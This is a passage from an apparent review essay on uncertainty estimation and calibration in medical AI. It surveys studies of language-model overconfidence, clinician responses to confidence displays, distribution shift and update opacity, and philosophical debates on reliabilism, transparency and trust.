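In *MedBayes-Lite*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025) tested an uncertainty layer on small language models answering multiple-choice medical exam questions. The layer ran each model 15 times with Monte Carlo dropout, averaged and recalibrated the probabilities, and abstained when confidence was low. It cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.23 to 0.33, a very large improvement. To imitate a distribution shift, the researchers also took models trained on one exam and tested them on questions from another. Without the layer, the models made confident errors on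 about 21% of the questions that keyword rules marked as high-severity, and adding it cut this almost to zero.

The layer did not make the models better at ranking wrong answers below right ones. A model can avoid confident errors by being less confident about everything, and these models were safer but answered fewer questions. Temperature scaling achieved the same calibration with less computation, and ensembles were better at ranking answers by risk. The layer did not benefit models that were already well calibrated.

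Large language models can also state their confidence in words, which is the signal a doctor using a chatbot is most likely to see. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, three such models looked for fractures in children's wrist X-rays and rated their own confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated its confidence at 90 for 99.4% of the images. For all three models, the ratings distinguished X-rays with fractures from those without about as well as chance, scoring between 0.49 and 0.52, where chance is 0.5.

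The probabilities a language model computes as it writes are more informative than the confidence it states. These models write text in small pieces called tokens and compute a probability for each possible next token, including the letter of a multiple-choice answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two signals on 2,487 exam questions. All the models stated a confidence above 80% whether they were right or wrong. Token probabilities were also mostly high, but were significantly more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was correct. Companies that sell access to a model do not always reveal these probabilities.

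A third method is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that leading models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were still overconfident by this measure on difficult clinical problems, although larger models did better than smaller ones. All the models named here date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The results are a good reason to test a new model's confidence before relying on it, but they don't show how well calibrated today's models are.

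### Do clinicians decide better?

A signal that identifies errors is useful only if clinicians respond to it well, and few researchers have tested whether they do. A 2025 review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found only two studies of the effect of showing clinicians how certain an AI was. In one of them, the display improved diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI was highly certain.

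*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment, a randomised trial in which 30 pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. Every pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI. For half the pharmacists, the AI showed only whether the pills matched on features such as colour and shape. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 predictions from repeated runs of the network, so a wide spread meant high uncertainty.

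Pharmacists made the right decision 91.3% of the time alone, 93.1% with the uncertainty histogram and 94.2% with the plain AI. Overall, their decisions were slightly worse with the histogram than with the plain AI. In every 100 bottles, calculated from the published rates, pharmacists with the histogram accepted about 1.2 of the 24 wrongly filled ones, compared with 2.3 for those with the plain AI. But they also rejected 5.7 of the 76 correctly filled bottles, compared with 3.5. The histogram seems to have made them more cautious about all bottles, including the correctly filled ones.

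Lester and colleagues consider this a worthwhile trade-off because a needless second check does far less harm than the wrong drug. In the trial, the display prevented one wrong drug for about every two needless rejections. However, nearly a quarter of the bottles were wrong, an alarming rate for a real pharmacy. If one bottle in 100 were wrong and pharmacists and AI otherwise performed as they did in the trial, there would be about 65 needless rejections for each wrong drug prevented.

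They also conclude that the display protected pharmacists when the AI approved a wrong drug, because pharmacists who saw it caught the error in 25 of 30 decisions (83.3%), compared with 23 of 30 (76.7%) for those using the plain AI. Each group had 15 pharmacists, and there were only two such bottles. A difference of two decisions is very weak evidence of protection from over-reliance, the benefit Grote most wants from an uncertainty signal.

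Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians read breast ultrasound images with help from an AI that was right 81% of the time. When the AI showed a confidence below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer, as one would hope, but their accuracy did not change significantly. When it showed a confidence of 90% or more, their accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than when they saw no confidence figure. Rezaeian and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance, but they found no significant rise in trust or agreement at high confidence. All the clinicians also completed the conditions in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results.

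In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts saw a model's classifications of blood cells together with uncertainty scores. They agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Some of these classifications had low uncertainty scores, so the experts were following a misleading score, which a display can't correct.

Other studies measure whether uncertainty information makes clinicians trust the AI more. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines a model had drawn on MRI scans. With uncertainty information, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and they spent about 39 seconds on each review instead of 45. Greater trust and faster reviews are an improvement only if the physicians still catch the model's mistakes. A randomised study at the University of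 California, San Francisco, is designed to measure diagnostic accuracy as well as trust.

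## Whether reliability and uncertainty signals are enough for trust

A hospital's model can become unreliable without anyone altering it, even if it has been well tested, has calibrated confidence scores, and is used by doctors who respond sensibly to those scores.

### When the world changes

Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory that makes severe cancer more likely. When their scans are unclear, the algorithm rightly diagnoses a serious form based on their postcode. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still diagnoses a serious form in such cases, and some patients have surgery they don't need.

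An uncertainty signal would probably miss this. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising odds in the light of evidence, shows why:

$$\text{odds after the scan} = \text{odds before the scan} \times \frac{P(\text{scan} \mid \text{serious})}{P(\text{scan} \mid \text{mild})}$$

Suppose unclear scans are equally common in serious and mild cancers. An unclear scan then doesn't change the probability that a cancer is serious, which is just the share of local cancers that are serious. If that share was 60% in the training data and is now 20%, the algorithm still gives 60%. A check for unfamiliar cases doesn't flag the case, because both the postcode and the type of scan are familiar. The models in an ensemble would also all give 60%, because they were trained on the same old data.

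A hospital might catch the problem by comparing the algorithm's answers with later outcomes. Sand, Durán and Jongsma (2022), in *Responsibility beyond design*, say that physicians' duties include monitoring a system for declining accuracy. But once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can observe whether it would have done any harm. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised controlled trials, not Durán and Jongsma's reliability indicators, can expose such overtreatment.

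"Only" is a little strong, because pathologists might notice that more of the removed tumours look mild. A trial would still give much better evidence, and a reliabilist can count the trial as a form of validation. The factory example is a good reason to repeat validation studies, but it does not show that reliability is the wrong standard.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes other causes of distribution shift. New software for health records can change the format of the data. Wealthier people may move into a poor area, bringing a different pattern of disease. A celebrity's diagnosis with a rare condition may lead many more people to seek medical attention for it. A signal that responds to unusual inputs has a fair chance of detecting the first two changes. It could easily miss the third, because each new patient may look ordinary even though the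 condition has become more or less common among the patients who come in.

### When the model changes

The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data, but then the model itself keeps changing. Véliz and colleagues compare black-box algorithms with aspirin, which doctors used long before anyone understood how it worked. Aspirin's mechanism stays the same, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new information.

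Updating a medical AI system can lead to what Hatherley calls "update opacity", where experts cannot say why the new version answers the same input differently. A doctor might enter identical findings for two patients, one before an update and one after, and get two different diagnoses. She can't assume that the newer diagnosis is better, because adding training data sometimes lowers accuracy.

Doctors learn from experience when to rely on a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which the joint performance of people and AI dropped after an update and recovered only as the people got used to the new version. Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score:

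$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

Suppose the old version is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 960, but the new one fails in 30 cases that the old one got right. The new version keeps 920 of the old one's 950 correct answers, a score of about 97%. Accuracy has risen by one percentage point, but the new version makes 30 new errors in cases where the doctor had good reason to expect a correct answer. Developers can aim for a higher score, but this tends to reduce the improvement in accuracy.

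An uncertainty signal could help more here than in the factory example. If the 30 new errors come with low confidence, the doctor can rely on the displayed confidence instead of her memory of the old version. This requires developers to recalibrate the model after every update. Hatherley suggests that, until better solutions exist, interpretable models may often be the best choice in high-stakes settings, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

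### Reliable for which patients, and in whose hands?

Hatherley also doubts that computational reliabilism can tell a doctor what to do when she and a model disagree. The theory seems to favour whichever is more reliable, but which one is more reliable can depend on the group of patients. If a patient is 80 and has kidney disease, for example, the model might do better than the doctor across all patients and among those with kidney disease, but worse among those over 75.

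Confidence scores have the same problem. Predictions marked 80% confident might be right 90% of the time in one group of patients and 60% in another. Testers can check narrower groups until they have too few cases, but someone still has to decide which similarities between patients matter.

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) propose assessing the person and the AI together. The pair achieves complementarity if it does better than either alone, which is the test Grote proposed for explanations. They count a record of complementarity among their indicators of reliability, along with calibrated confidence, rules for abstention and procedures for telling users about updates. This gives uncertainty signals a more definite place in Durán's theory than they had in the 2021 reply. A patient or regulator can also use the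 indicators to judge whether to accept what the doctor and AI decide together.

Ferrario and colleagues consider complementarity, where a doctor and an AI do better together than either does alone, neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. An AI that never errs is reliable, yet no pair can beat it. A doctor and an AI that are right 40% and 45% of the time are complementary if they reach 50% together, though they are still wrong half the time. The pair's record is also available only in hindsight, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to accept the answer in front of her.

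Complementarity, where a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, is hard to achieve. A meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI often did better than people alone, but on average did not beat the better of the person alone and the AI alone. On prediction tasks, they did worse on average than the better of the two. Ferrario and colleagues add that displaying the AI's confidence does not reliably produce complementarity, which fits the mixed results from pharmacists and ultrasound readers.

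### Values inside a recommendation

An accurate prediction can still lead to a recommendation that is wrong for the patient. Véliz and colleagues imagine a black-box algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on assumptions about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can examine them. Véliz and colleagues think this may undermine the patient's autonomy and informed consent.

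Suppose treatment A gives 30 months of life on average, 12 of them with severe side effects, and treatment B gives 24 months, 2 of them with severe side effects. Let *w* be the value of a month with severe side effects as a fraction of a good month. A is then worth more than B only if

$$18 + 12w > 22 + 2w, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w > 0.4$$

A system built to maximise survival recommends A to everyone. It may have a well-calibrated 95% confidence that A gives the longer life. But B is the better treatment for a patient whose *w* is 0.2, and she can't tell this from the 95% figure.

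Diagnoses can also depend on value judgments, because somebody has to decide what counts as healthy. If the training labels treat every blood pressure above some level as a disease, a model can match those labels perfectly and still diagnose disease in people whom many doctors would leave untreated.

Supporters of "design publicity" want developers to disclose the goals and standards they chose for a system, how they translated these into a design, how well the system performs, and how retraining affects its outputs. Developers can do this without opening the black box. If they disclosed that the system maximises survival, the patient who dreads side effects would know to ask about B. Developers of a skin classifier could also show a patient how successive versions classified the same mole, which would at least reveal the effects of updates. But developers can disclose only the values they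 know about, and they may not notice a contested definition of disease in labels they took from ordinary practice.

Some relevant values belong to the patient and never enter the system. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) describe a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. An imagined system, PE-TER, recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The evidence on such small clots is mixed, and the patient is worried about blood thinners because of earlier bad experiences.

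Pozzi and colleagues reject any general rule that a doctor who disagrees with the system should defer to it, overrule it or ask a colleague. They think the disagreement can be valuable. A good uncertainty signal might show that PE-TER had learned from few patients with this combination of conditions. The doctor would still have to ask about the patient's worries, which is why Starke, Drogt and Jongsma want a separate notice when a system lacks such information.

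### What transparency could add

Design publicity does not settle whether doctors also need to know how a model reached a particular answer. Véliz and colleagues noticed that Durán and Jongsma call transparency necessary but also write that computational reliabilism "does not require transparency". If belief in an output requires reliability, and nobody can establish reliability without transparency, then transparency is necessary.

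In their reply, Durán and Jongsma call reliabilism "a genuine alternative to transparency" and do not explain the word "necessary". The word was probably a slip, because if transparency were necessary, their own regress argument would count against trusting any black box.

A reliabilist can also value transparency. Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, welcomes Durán and Jongsma's reliabilism but argues that they undervalue some transparency methods because they conflate different types of opacity. In machine learning, opacity traditionally means a mismatch between calculations over a huge number of variables and human-scale reasoning. A method that describes the main factors behind a model's output in familiar terms could reduce this mismatch even if nobody can follow every step.

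In the factory example, suppose an interpretable model lists the patient's postcode as the main reason for its 60% estimate. A local doctor who knows that the factory has closed can discount the estimate, even though no uncertainty signal has warned her. A confidence score doesn't give her a reason she can check against her own knowledge.

Explanations added to a black box afterwards are less dependable. Véliz and colleagues suggest that transparency might protect doctors from complacency. But Hatherley cites one study in which explanations made users overconfident, and another in which a black box with explanations sometimes performed worse than the black box alone. A reliabilist should therefore ask whether each explanation method helps doctors catch more errors, just as they should for uncertainty displays.

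*Response* (2026), a reply to Durán and Jongsma in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, calls their foundational propositions "technically unsound". It objects that they treat AI and machine learning as monolithic, mistake unexplained correlations for opacity, and neglect established methods for handling uncertainty and causal inference. The objection about opacity seems to miss their definition, which concerns steps that nobody can survey. Durán and Jongsma also already include the rigorous validation that *Response* recommends among their indicators.

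Causal inference is a more serious omission. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk could not predict what would happen if doctors relied on the score and gave those patients less care. Doctors could not have learned of this limitation from a small margin of uncertainty around the score.

### Preventing the next error

In *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, Lang accepts computational reliabilism and agrees that doctors can answer for machines they don't fully understand. But deciding whom to blame does not stop a mistake from happening again. Hospitals reduce errors by investigating each failure and removing its causes, which may be impossible if the cause lies inside a black box. Lang asks whether we must accept that a system is 97% accurate and that an unidentified 3% of patients will remain victims. Retraining may correct the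 flaw only after the mistake has been repeated many times, or never.

Durán and Jongsma reply that responsibility includes preventing harm as well as answering for it afterwards, and that doctors need training to recognise risks. This is reasonable, but it does not explain how a hospital could find the cause of an error. Nyholm, Lang and a colleague later proposed that stakeholders voluntarily take some responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. This settles who should answer to the patient, but not how to prevent the error from happening again.

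An uncertainty signal partly solves this problem. If the signal showed high uncertainty for the patient the system failed, the hospital can send similar cases to a doctor in future without knowing why the system failed. If it showed low uncertainty, investigators can collect similar cases and measure how often the system fails on them. Doctors learn which patients should avoid a drug in a similar way, often before anyone understands why the drug harms them. Lang's objection still holds for confident errors that share no recognisable feature.

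### Does epistemology come first?

Grote's 2021 commentary treats the ethical problems of medical AI as largely problems of knowledge. *Machine learning in healthcare and the methodological priority of epistemology over ethics* (2024) argues at length for addressing the problems of knowledge first. Models support the decisions of doctors and patients, but their unreliability and opacity make it hard to know what to infer from their outputs. Grote thinks these difficulties underlie many of the ethical problems, so the best approach is to isolate the epistemic part of each and find norms of good reasoning for it. He applies this approach to trust, responsibility, paternalism and fairness.

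Critics of this order argue that ethics can also change what a doctor should believe. Imagine that a reliable system diagnoses melanoma, recommends chemotherapy and gives a sound explanation. Chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which may require a blood transfusion, and this patient refuses transfusions on principle. According to the critics, the doctor is no longer justified in believing that chemotherapy is the best treatment overall, and the system should produce a new recommendation that takes the refusal into account. A system that can't do this reduces the patient to a source of data, when she should be able to contribute what she knows. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this wrong "epistemic objectification".

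The example is a weaker argument against Grote than it looks. The critics accept that the doctor can still believe chemotherapy is biologically the best treatment. Only her belief about the best treatment for this patient changes, and that belief always depended partly on the patient's values.

A better argument for the critics comes from asking how much uncertainty matters. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has a disease and *H* the harm of treating one who does not. A doctor who weighs the two should treat if the probability of disease, *p*, satisfies

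$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, a doctor should treat when the risk is above 10%. If the benefit is only two thirds of the harm, she should treat when the risk is above 60%. A model that puts the risk between 20% and 40% is precise enough for either threshold, since she should treat under the first and wait under the second. But that range doesn't settle the decision for a doctor whose threshold is 35%.

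Whether a model is too uncertain to use therefore depends on how bad the possible mistakes are. Developers who decide when a system should abstain have already judged how bad those mistakes are. Grote can still recommend starting with the epistemic problem, because his claim is about the best method, but designing a useful warning requires some ethical judgement.

### Relying on a machine and trusting a doctor

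Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that we can rely on AI but cannot trust it. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again, but he doesn't trust her the way a patient trusts the GP who has supported him through 15 years of chronic illness. On several philosophical accounts, trusting someone requires believing that they have goodwill towards you or care about your interests. On others, it includes believing that they ought to do what you are counting on them to do. AI has no motives, and it makes no sense to blame it for a missed diagnosis. Hatherley worries that if AI outperforms doctors and doctors have to defer to it, patients will depend on something that cannot care about them.

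In *Medical AI*, Mainz responds by asking whether trust is really the issue. It is not the issue in Durán and Jongsma's argument, because they use "trust" to mean justified belief in a system's results, and replacing the word with "reliance" would not affect their argument. The same is true of Grote's argument, since a doctor needs to know when a model is likely to be wrong whether or not she trusts it.

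The distinction matters more for the patient. An uncertainty signal cannot give a machine goodwill or obligations, so it cannot make AI trustworthy in Hatherley's sense. But the doctor has both, and a good signal lets her tell her patient honestly how certain a diagnosis is.

Starke and colleagues make a similar distinction about humility. They deny that AI can have humility as a virtue, because it lacks knowledge and self-awareness, but they think designers can build systems that show their limits and encourage doctors to acknowledge their own. They warn that a system can also mislead doctors by sounding doubtful when the evidence is very strong.
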